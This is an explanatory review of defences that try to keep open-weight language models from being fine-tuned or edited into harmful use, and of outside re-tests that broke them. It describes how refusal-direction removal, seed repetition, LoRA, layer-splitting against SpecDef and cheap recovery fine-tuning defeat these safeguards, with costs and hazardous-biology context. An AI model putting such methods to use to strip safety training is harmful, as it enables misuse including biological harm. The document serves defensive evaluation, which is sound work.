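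change in ordinary loss ≈ −step size × (g_harm · g_ord)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. In a model with two weights, suppose g_harm is (1, 2) and the step size is 0.01.

| g_ord | Cosine between the gradients | Effect of the attacker's step on ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.8 | Falls by 0.04 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | No change |
| (−2, −1) | −0.8 | Rises by 0.04 |

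In the last row, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM searches for weights where the gradients oppose each other in this way, while the model still works normally. It minimises

total loss = −log(loss on harmful answers) + a × loss on refusals + b × cosine(g_harm, g_ord)

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and each extra step does more damage. The second teaches the model to refuse. It also turned out to protect ordinary ability, which fell almost to the level of guessing without this term. The third makes attacks damage the model's ability, which stayed largely intact under attack when this term was left out.

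Minimising the cosine is hard because the developer has to know how both gradients change when the weights change. Calculating this exactly requires a number for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10^19 numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the change by calculating each gradient twice, once at the current weights and once at slightly shifted ones.

In one experiment, SEAM was trained on 7 of 14 harm categories and attacked with examples from the other 7. Harmfulness here is a classifier's average score in per cent, and ability is average accuracy on four general tests.

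| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack made an undefended model harmful and left it almost as able as before, but it wrecked the SEAM model. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main test met that standard, though the weakest attack in this table narrowly does.

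An attacker might try to offset the damage by mixing ordinary examples with the harmful ones. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the SEAM model kept its ability at 50.8%, but its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack designed to gain one harmful skill while keeping general ability would do better.

### Defences against removing a refusal direction

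SEAM's trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Someone who removes a refusal direction never calculates it, which helps explain why this edit succeeded so often against SEAM in the tests by Kuo and colleagues. In the same paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, they propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which applies TAR's idea to this edit. At each training step, the developer

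1. calculates a refusal direction for every layer,
2. removes each one in turn and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely,
3. calculates how to make those answers less likely in the edited model, and
4. applies that change to the unedited model, along with a second change that preserves its answers to safe examples.

On Gemma3-1B-IT, a small Google model, ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%. These are large reductions, but the edit still worked about half the time or more. The simulated attack removes one direction from one layer, so the protection may not extend to edits that do not target a direction, such as Weidmann's.

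Changing how a model words its refusals may also help. If a model always declines with the same short apology, a single direction in its activations may be enough to trigger the refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train models on longer refusals that also explain why the request is harmful. This should spread the refusal signal over more of the activations, so that more of it remains after someone removes one direction.

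The signal might spread even further if developers build it in during pre-training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, October 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-weight model. Other researchers had pre-trained the versions on different mixtures of text, so the comparison shows which kinds of text help refusals survive the removal of a direction.

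| Pre-training text | Refusals of harmful requests after the edit |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Fell |
| Only text that classifiers rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Fell sharply, from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus labels marking harmful content | Fell slightly |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus examples of refusals | Fell less than without the examples |
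| All of these | Changed least |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining ingredients distributes safety more widely through the model. Their results fit that explanation but do not test it directly, because the researchers counted refusals and did not measure how the safety signal was distributed. They also call training on refusals alone fragile, although none of the six versions had refusal examples without the rewritten text.

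The evidence is also thin because each model received only 50 harmful requests, which gives a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, and the researchers used only one simple method to find the direction. The same method had no effect on Qwen3-14B, a model without this pre-training. As Young advises, the full mixture still needs testing against several kinds of edit before a developer relies on it.

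### What the designs assume and what they cost

Each design protects against an attacker who behaves roughly as its developers expected.

| Design | Attacker it suits | Reported cost before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tunes for about 500 steps, in ways similar to the simulated attacks | 7.5 to 12.6 points on general questions when protecting knowledge; conversation score down from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 when protecting refusals |
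| RepNoise | Fine-tunes on data like the developer's harmful examples | At most 2 points on seven tests |
| Circuit breakers | Writes prompts or alters activations, but leaves the weights alone | 0.5 points on average; refusals of ordinary requests up from 2.2% to 6.2% |
| SEAM | Follows the gradient of harmful examples | 0.8 points on average |
| ART | Removes a direction from one layer | Refusals of harmless requests up from 0% to 11% |

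Because the methods are public, an attacker can often find out which one a developer used and choose a weight edit it doesn't cover. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences built in before release may share limitations against attackers who adapt.

The performance losses in the table were measured on different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Most of the figures also come from the designs' own developers. When Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its MMLU score fell from 68% to 63%, a much larger loss than Wang and colleagues had found on Llama-2-7B.

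The trade-off between protection and ability is clearest in TAR. When Tamirisa and colleagues quadrupled the weight on the tamper-resistance term, accuracy on hazardous biology questions after the attacks fell 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on general questions before any attack fell 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

People download open-weight models partly to fine-tune them, so a defence should also allow harmless training. Early results are fairly good. RepNoise models learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as undefended ones, and SEAM models kept their ability after training on harmless questions that sounded dangerous. A TAR model protected against biology attacks improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions after training on economics texts, while its hazardous-biology score rose by only 2 points.

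Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a TAR model may lose general ability if a user fine-tunes it on data that contains hazardous material, even by accident. A virology laboratory that fine-tunes a protected model on its own papers could therefore get a worse model, and the defence cannot distinguish the laboratory from an attacker.

### Whether slowing an attacker can work at all

Much of this research aims to slow down harmful training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines the speed of fine-tuning and whether a developer can permanently reduce it.

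The speed of gradient descent depends heavily on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots the minimum. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Any step size above 0.002 makes the weights overshoot by more with each step in the steep direction. A step size of 0.001 is safe, but each step then closes only 0.1% of the remaining distance in the flat direction, so halving that distance takes about 693 steps. If both curvatures were 1, a single step of size 1 would reach the minimum.

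For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients needs roughly

steps ≈ distance × √(2 × curvature ÷ error)

Here the distance is between the released weights and the ones the attacker wants, the curvature is the loss's largest curvature in any direction, and the error is how far above its minimum the attacker will accept the loss. Raising the curvature 100-fold makes the attack take ten times as many steps.

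A developer could in theory increase the distance instead, but pre-training leaves a model close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to move it further away have not worked well. Trapping the attacker in a region with no downhill path is also unpromising, because such regions are rare in large networks and hard to find. Rosati and colleagues conclude that curvature is the only practical target.

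A proposed method called spectral deformation, or SpecDef, raises curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, a layer with one weight that multiplies its input by 2 can be replaced by two layers that multiply by 2,000 and then by 0.001. Adding 0.001 to the original weight changes the output by 0.05%, while adding 0.001 to the second new weight doubles the output. To avoid wrecking the model, an attacker has to change the weights in steps so small that the computer rounds them away. In a real model, SpecDef takes the directions that a table of weights stretches most, stretches them further, and adds a second table that cancels the change.

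SpecDef is quick and initially looks very effective. Altering ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on general tests changed by at most about a point, even when SpecDef multiplied the chosen values by a billion. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge by ordinary fine-tuning broke the model, whatever the step size. In the same test, fine-tuning overcame all the earlier defences the researchers tried, including TAR and RepNoise. Training algorithms that account for curvature also failed against SpecDef once the multiplier was large enough. A small multiplier can help the attacker, though, because larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps remain stable.

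None of this protects against someone who knows how SpecDef works. Such a person can multiply each pair of tables back together and recover the original layer. Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide the pairs, because they had proved that an attacker can overcome any defence of this type. The proof has two parts. Under certain technical conditions, only the tables of weights can raise the curvature without limit. And if the greatest stretch in any table is M, an attacker can replace each layer with k layers that together do the same thing, so that

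greatest stretch after the change = M^(1/k)

If M is 1,000,000, splitting each layer in two reduces the greatest stretch to 1,000, and splitting it into six reduces it to 10. If the developer squares M to 1,000,000,000,000, the attacker needs twelve layers instead of six to reduce the stretch to 10, which only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on a model with 360 million weights whose refusals normally disappeared within ten fine-tuning steps. They applied SpecDef to every layer, which more than doubled the number of weights. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger to undo the defence. With a multiplier of 10 million, the attacker had to make it about ten times larger, which raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase in computation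 would raise the cost of the attack calculated earlier from $26 to $260.

The theorem does not prove that every defence in this section must fail, because the claim that only curvature matters rests partly on the poor record of the alternatives, and because SEAM aims to ruin the attacked model as well as slow the attack. But the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that slowing training will keep out a determined attacker.

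Rosati and colleagues see more use for such methods when nobody is trying to defeat them, for example to stop a business from accidentally weakening a guardrail. Even then, SpecDef is indiscriminate, blocking harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning. A hospital could run the protected model but could not fine-tune it on its own records without first removing the protection.

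## Checking a claim of tamper resistance

Most of the evidence for TAR, RepNoise and similar defences comes from the researchers who designed them. Defences have usually done much worse in second-party tests, where they are attacked by people who did not build them, than in their designers' own tests. Some of the successful attacks were new, but others only changed details that the designers had kept fixed in their own attacks.

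### Re-testing TAR and RepNoise

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the protected models that the designers had published. They tested the same threat as each original paper, fine-tuning by someone with the weights, and changed the original tests one detail at a time.

The first detail was random variation between runs. The original RepNoise test gave the model the attacker's examples in the same order every time, so it always produced the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. The designers' published scores fell within the range of the new runs, so their result was real but not typical.

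TAR had the same problem. Its designers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous-biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times with different random seeds. The best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, not far below the original model's 70%.

An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result, so on average

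cost of a success = cost of one run ÷ share of runs that succeed

If one run in five succeeds, the defence has raised the average number of runs an attacker needs from one to five. A tester who runs the attack only once has an 80% chance of reporting that it failed.

The fine-tuning program also affected the results. The designers of both defences had written their own, but with a widely used standard program, the same attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise did no better than the unprotected model.

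Small differences in training settings also changed the results for TAR. One attack from the original paper worked only some of the time, but a slightly different schedule of step sizes made it succeed every time. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacks step by step to find out why. In the first few steps on a TAR model, the gradients were so large that they pushed the weights too far and ruined the model. Much of TAR's apparent strength may have come from this unstable start, which an attacker can avoid.

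The last problem was that the version of the TAR paper Qi and colleagues examined averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on the same data. Only two used LoRA, which the designers themselves had found largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is (26 × 25 + 2 × 65) ÷ 28, or about 28%. This makes the defence look successful, even though any attacker can choose one of the two attacks that work.

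### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

The usual hazardous-biology test gives a model a multiple-choice question without chat formatting and takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer. The first version of TAR scored about 25% on it, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. Accuracy rose above 45% without any attack. TAR's designers had meanwhile found that they had accidentally included biology text in the training data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They released a second version trained without that text, and changing the format no longer raised accuracy.

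Harmless fine-tuning brought the knowledge back under both defences. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers. For TAR, training on text that the designers had wanted the model to remember was enough. Neither set of examples contained the recovered information, so it must have stayed in the weights. Qi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to be cautious about claiming that a method makes a model "unlearn" something.

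TAR also did more damage than its original tests had suggested. The table gives scores in per cent before any attack.

| Test | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

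A developer who looked only at the hazardous-biology score would have missed several problems with these models. They lost about ten points on a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, but often wrote nonsense when they had to write their own answers. They also answered more harmful requests on other subjects, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the old refusal training. The second version revealed less biology knowledge than the first but often failed on harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

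### Seven defences under one test

Defences are hard to compare when each is re-tested separately. *TamperBench* applied seven defences to each of three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and tested the resulting 21 models with the same attacks and 40-trial searches as the undefended ones.

Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, their average harmfulness scores after malicious attacks were within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

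The TAR model that its designers published did somewhat better. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, the largest improvement among the five published defences that TamperBench tested. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

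These tests used each defence with the settings from its original paper, and some of the defences were designed for a weaker attacker. TamperBench therefore also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Tuning helped. Booster reduced harmfulness after this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the defence's damage to general ability.

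None of this carried over to the full-strength LoRA attack, after which every version of both defences scored at least 0.82. A tuned defence might still help a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples, but someone who wants to remove the guardrail can use more harmful data.

### The gap between designers' and outsiders' results

Casper and colleagues describe defences that last for thousands of examples in their designers' tests but only several hundred steps in outsiders' tests. The gap is partly due to measuring one in examples and the other in steps. They add that models with the longest-lasting defences tend to lose much of their knowledge and fluency. Results for TAR can be compared in steps alone.

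TAR's designers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In 2026 Rosati and colleagues, several of whom had worked on RepNoise, measured how many steps it took to bring nine defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 60% accuracy on hazardous biology. At the most effective of five step sizes for each model, TAR took 66 steps, the most of the nine, while RepNoise took 30 and the undefended model took 10. At the smallest step size, TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that setting would have reported that the defence held.

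A defence can also look tamper-resistant because its designer stopped the test attack early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and argued that each protects against a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and fine-tuned them on harmful examples for 3,375 steps, measuring the models' harmfulness and ability along the way.

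Three step sizes gave 72 runs on defended models. Harmfulness rose between release and the end of the run in all 72, by an average of 0.372, but the size of the rise varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B. It kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but it had reduced the model's average accuracy on four general tests from 66% to 43% before the attack began. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.241 while accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, so the attacker would have gained a poor model. Each run used a single random seed and the same collection of harmful examples, so other attacks could give better or worse results.

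The longest of these attacks processed 27,000 examples, at eight per step. Even if each example contained 200 tokens, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 11 minutes on one GPU and cost around 50 cents at $3 an hour.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers, which identify what is in a picture, went through a similar series of failures. An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture that cause the classifier to mistake a cat for a dog, for example. To find those changes, the attacker again uses a gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. Many defences relied on making that gradient useless.

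For example, a defence might round every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The calculated gradient is therefore zero, and the program looks immune to attack. But changing the pixel to 0.56 rounds it to 0.6, which can still alter the answer. An attacker can work out well enough which pixels to change by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

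*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, described this problem in 2018. Carlini later worked on the re-test of TAR and RepNoise. TAR's unstable first steps resemble the earlier failures because in both cases the defence disrupted the usual attack method but left the underlying weakness in place.

Security researchers responded by demanding adaptive attacks, which testers design to defeat a particular defence after studying how it works. They also recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of steps it runs and checking that doubling the steps does not increase success. Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2019 guide in which Carlini and others observe that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

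The same pattern has appeared with language models. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against harmful prompts and hidden instructions, and defeated most of them with adaptive attacks. Someone who holds the weights has many more ways to adapt than these attackers, who could change only the model's input.

### What defenders can say in reply

Designers can answer that they never promised to stop every attack. Qi and colleagues agree that a narrow claim can be useful and compare it with the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, but the rating doesn't mean that it can't be opened. Rosati and colleagues similarly separate a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidents, from a "security regime", where someone is trying to defeat the defence.

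This answer is fair for some second-party tests. TAR and SEAM were meant to withstand fine-tuning, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested them by removing refusal directions. For SEAM, that raised the rate of harmful responses on one set of requests from 0% to 96%, which shows the limits of the claim without disproving it. But the answer doesn't apply to the re-test of TAR and RepNoise, which used the kind of attack the designers had set out to stop.

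A defence could also be worth having if it only makes an attack somewhat more expensive. TAR raises the number of steps needed from 10 to 66, but the attack cost only a few cents to begin with, so it still costs very little. A modest increase would matter more if the attack required something scarce, such as expert time or data that is hard to find.

The second-party tests broke defences by running the same attack five times, or by using a few minutes of computing. Designers sometimes object that no defence could survive an attacker with unlimited resources. That is true, and Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch, but the second-party tests did not assume such an attacker. A designer who thinks a test was unrealistic should state a budget for the attacker and show that the defence holds below it.

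Outsiders can also set up a defence badly and then blame it for failing. TamperBench's tuned versions show that settings matter, at least against weak attacks. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the designers' own published models and checking their work with both teams. Designers who publish their protected weights make fair tests like this possible.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

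A developer, customer or regulator who hears that a model resists tampering can ask:

1. Which kinds of tampering does the claim cover, and how much effort by the attacker?
2. Did the testers repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result?
3. Did they design any attacks to defeat this particular defence?
4. Did they continue the attacks well past the length that the defence was trained on, and run the same attacks on an undefended model?
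5. How did the defence affect writing, maths, programming and harmless questions close to the forbidden subject?
6. Do the results hold with other training data, prompt formats and judges?
7. Has anyone outside the team tested the published model?

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, makes a claim of this kind for a defence called PATCHER. Like TAR, PATCHER trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. It saves the total change that a 300-step attack makes to the weights, then uses that saved change for the next 1,000 steps of defensive training. In each step it minimises

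total loss = ½ × loss on refusals with the saved change added to the weights + ½ × loss on refusals without it

Reusing the change makes longer simulated attacks affordable. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary refusal training.

The claim covers full fine-tuning. In the main test, the designers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of about four-fifths maths problems and one-fifth harmful examples. They attacked a model with ordinary refusal training in the same way, repeated each attack with five seeds, and reported the average and the spread, but not the worst run. This procedure is better than the original tests of TAR and RepNoise. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, first with ordinary refusal training and then with PATCHER.

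| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | AdvBench requests | BeaverTails requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection used in PATCHER's training | 56 → 18 | 39 → 18 | 59 → 27 |
| A second collection | 70 → 37 | 30 → 19 | 67 → 48 |
| A third collection | 76 → 71 | 25 → 16 | 71 → 57 |

PATCHER works best when the attacker's examples resemble the ones in its training. With the third collection, it made little difference on AdvBench. It also did less well on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where the attack with familiar examples still got answers to 56% of AdvBench requests, compared with 91% under ordinary refusal training.

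The result depends even more on the judge. By the main judge's grades, PATCHER cut the average success rate of the attack with familiar examples from 51% to 21%, a reduction of about 60%. Four other judges also ranked PATCHER first, but by their scores the reduction was only 22% to 27%. With one of them, the rates on HEx-PHI were nearly the same, at 17.0% and 16.2%. A student checked a sample of the main judge's grades and agreed that 108 of the 139 answers it had marked as harmful were harmful.

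PATCHER's designers also looked for attacks that would defeat it. Their main test had used the same step size as the attacks simulated during training. When they varied the settings, the attack success rate ranged from 4% with one training algorithm to 45% with another. The rate also exceeded 40% with a method that trains the model away from refusals as well as towards harmful answers. With LoRA, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary refusal training at one step size. At a larger step size, the success rate passed 60%, though the other defences did worse still. The designers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest simulating a wider range of attacks during training.

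PATCHER seems to damage the model less than TAR does. After harmless fine-tuning, PATCHER models scored at least as well as ordinary models on general knowledge and instruction following. But they learned maths less well through LoRA than through full fine-tuning, reaching 17% to 20% accuracy instead of 30%, which could inconvenience honest users who lack the resources for full fine-tuning. The PATCHER paper includes no test like the one that showed TAR had trouble with harmless biology.

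No outside group appears to have published a test of PATCHER yet. An obvious first test would be to edit the model without fine-tuning, such as by removing refusal directions, because all the adaptive attacks in the paper train the model.

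## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Defences such as TAR and PATCHER try to stop an attacker from bringing out what a model has already learned. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training text, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

### Why missing knowledge should cost more to restore

Training a model on a hundred compliant answers can make it comply with thousands of other requests, because it already has the knowledge to answer them. But those answers contain very little virology, so a model with no prior knowledge of the subject would stop refusing virology questions and still lack the knowledge to answer them.

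Unlearning tries to remove the same knowledge from a finished model, but Che and colleagues reversed most of the unlearning within about 16 gradient steps. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) asked whether better unlearning would solve the problem. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

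All three models now handled Korean as if they had never seen any. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on Korean text for 500 steps, the once-bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. An experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern. Training a model to behave as if it lacked some knowledge had left traces of that knowledge in its weights that no test of its outputs could detect.

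For a model that never had the knowledge,

cost of restoring it = cost of finding and preparing the text + cost of training on it

Both costs are small for an attacker who only wants to remove a refusal. With a filtered model, either could be large.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the training text. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They wanted to keep out "proxy" knowledge, which is biology closely related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

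Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents in the main phase passed this search and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents sorted the rest by content. This stage could keep an article that mentions pathogens in salad, for example. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and all the filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

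The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter differed only in the final phase, where it used the classifier and dropped 4.96%.

A model can get 46% of the questions in WMDP-Bio right without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore measured the result on two harder versions. One dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. The other didn't show the model the options, and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

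The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the ordinary test. On the version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on harmful text, lowered scores further. Filtering caused no visible net loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. Before any tampering, filtering was about as good as the best training-based defence.

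### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

The difference appeared under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject, in two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the attack took

305,000,000 ÷ (16 × 2,048) ≈ 9,300 steps

which the paper rounds up to 10,000. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than models with circuit breakers. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps at most, so O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers too, while the filtered models learned no dangerous biology from it.

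Optimised changes to the activations did better than the other kinds of tampering. They raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but had no such effect when the models could not see the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes taught the models how to guess at multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

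They also tried to misinform the models, not just keep them ignorant, by adding false biology to the training text. This failed, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised scores on the dangerous-biology test, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at spotting plausible answers.

The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues attacked had a much smaller advantage, 150 steps against 125. But they measured accuracy on the training questions, which a model can memorise. An attacker who wants help with other problems needs the model to learn the subject.

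The result is much less impressive in dollar terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run, which they describe as enough to recover the lost performance, costs about $50. The conversion used earlier for a model of this size gives about $26.

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be obtaining the training text. Producing the WMDP training and test sets cost more than $200,000, and genuinely hazardous material would be harder to write and check. The figure is a rough guide to an attacker's costs, since it covers questions in several subjects and an attacker might manage with cruder data. Once one person has paid for a good data set, others can copy it, as they can an altered model.

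### Viral proteins and an $80 recovery

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models. These models represent a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and developers train them to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use them to make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Most such models have open weights, and filtering is their usual safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could publish their weights.

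The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked, and it worked better on larger models. One test measured how well a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without the filter, but only 0.071 higher with it. On other proteins, the difference was almost the same, at 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

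Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. The table shows how much computation a model trained with the broadest filter needs to match an unfiltered one at guessing hidden letters in viral proteins. The prices assume $4 per GPU-hour.

| Model size (weights) | Operations, in units of 10^18 | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
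| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Training the largest model from scratch takes about 5,700 of these units by the usual formula, so the attacker does less than half a per cent of that work. The repaired models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain.

An attacker can recover part of the ability without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports related problems in genome models. The filtered models quickly regained some of the excluded knowledge, for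 example by generalising from one species to another in the same genus, and simple classifiers could extract some dual-use information from their activations.

These tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls far short of the ability to make a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, using one design, and for fewer steps than the original version of that design. Their results suggest that longer training would widen the gap that filtering creates.

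### The weak effect in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training text of gpt-oss for hazardous material, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text it took from several biology data sets. To test the effect of the halving, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology text had not been cut this way. After OpenAI trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

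OpenAI concluded that filtering had produced no easy safety gains. It added that an attacker might not gain much by giving gpt-oss the missing text, since the model did not obviously lack biology knowledge. Both conclusions are weak evidence about strict filtering, because the comparison tested the effect of halving some biology data and the two models also differed in many other ways.

### Why the results differ

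The results of Deep Ignorance and the protein study are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, undoing the filter cost well under $100 of computing. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that this is far more than it costs to undo other defences, whereas Maiwald and colleagues, in the protein study, stress that almost anyone could afford it.

The bigger difference is how easily an attacker can get the missing data. Public databases hold most of the relevant protein sequences in a standard format, ready for training. A language model needs explanations, procedures and context from many kinds of documents, which somebody has to find and select. The skill an attacker needs may be falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models as one way language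 models could raise the risk. It describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, not block them.

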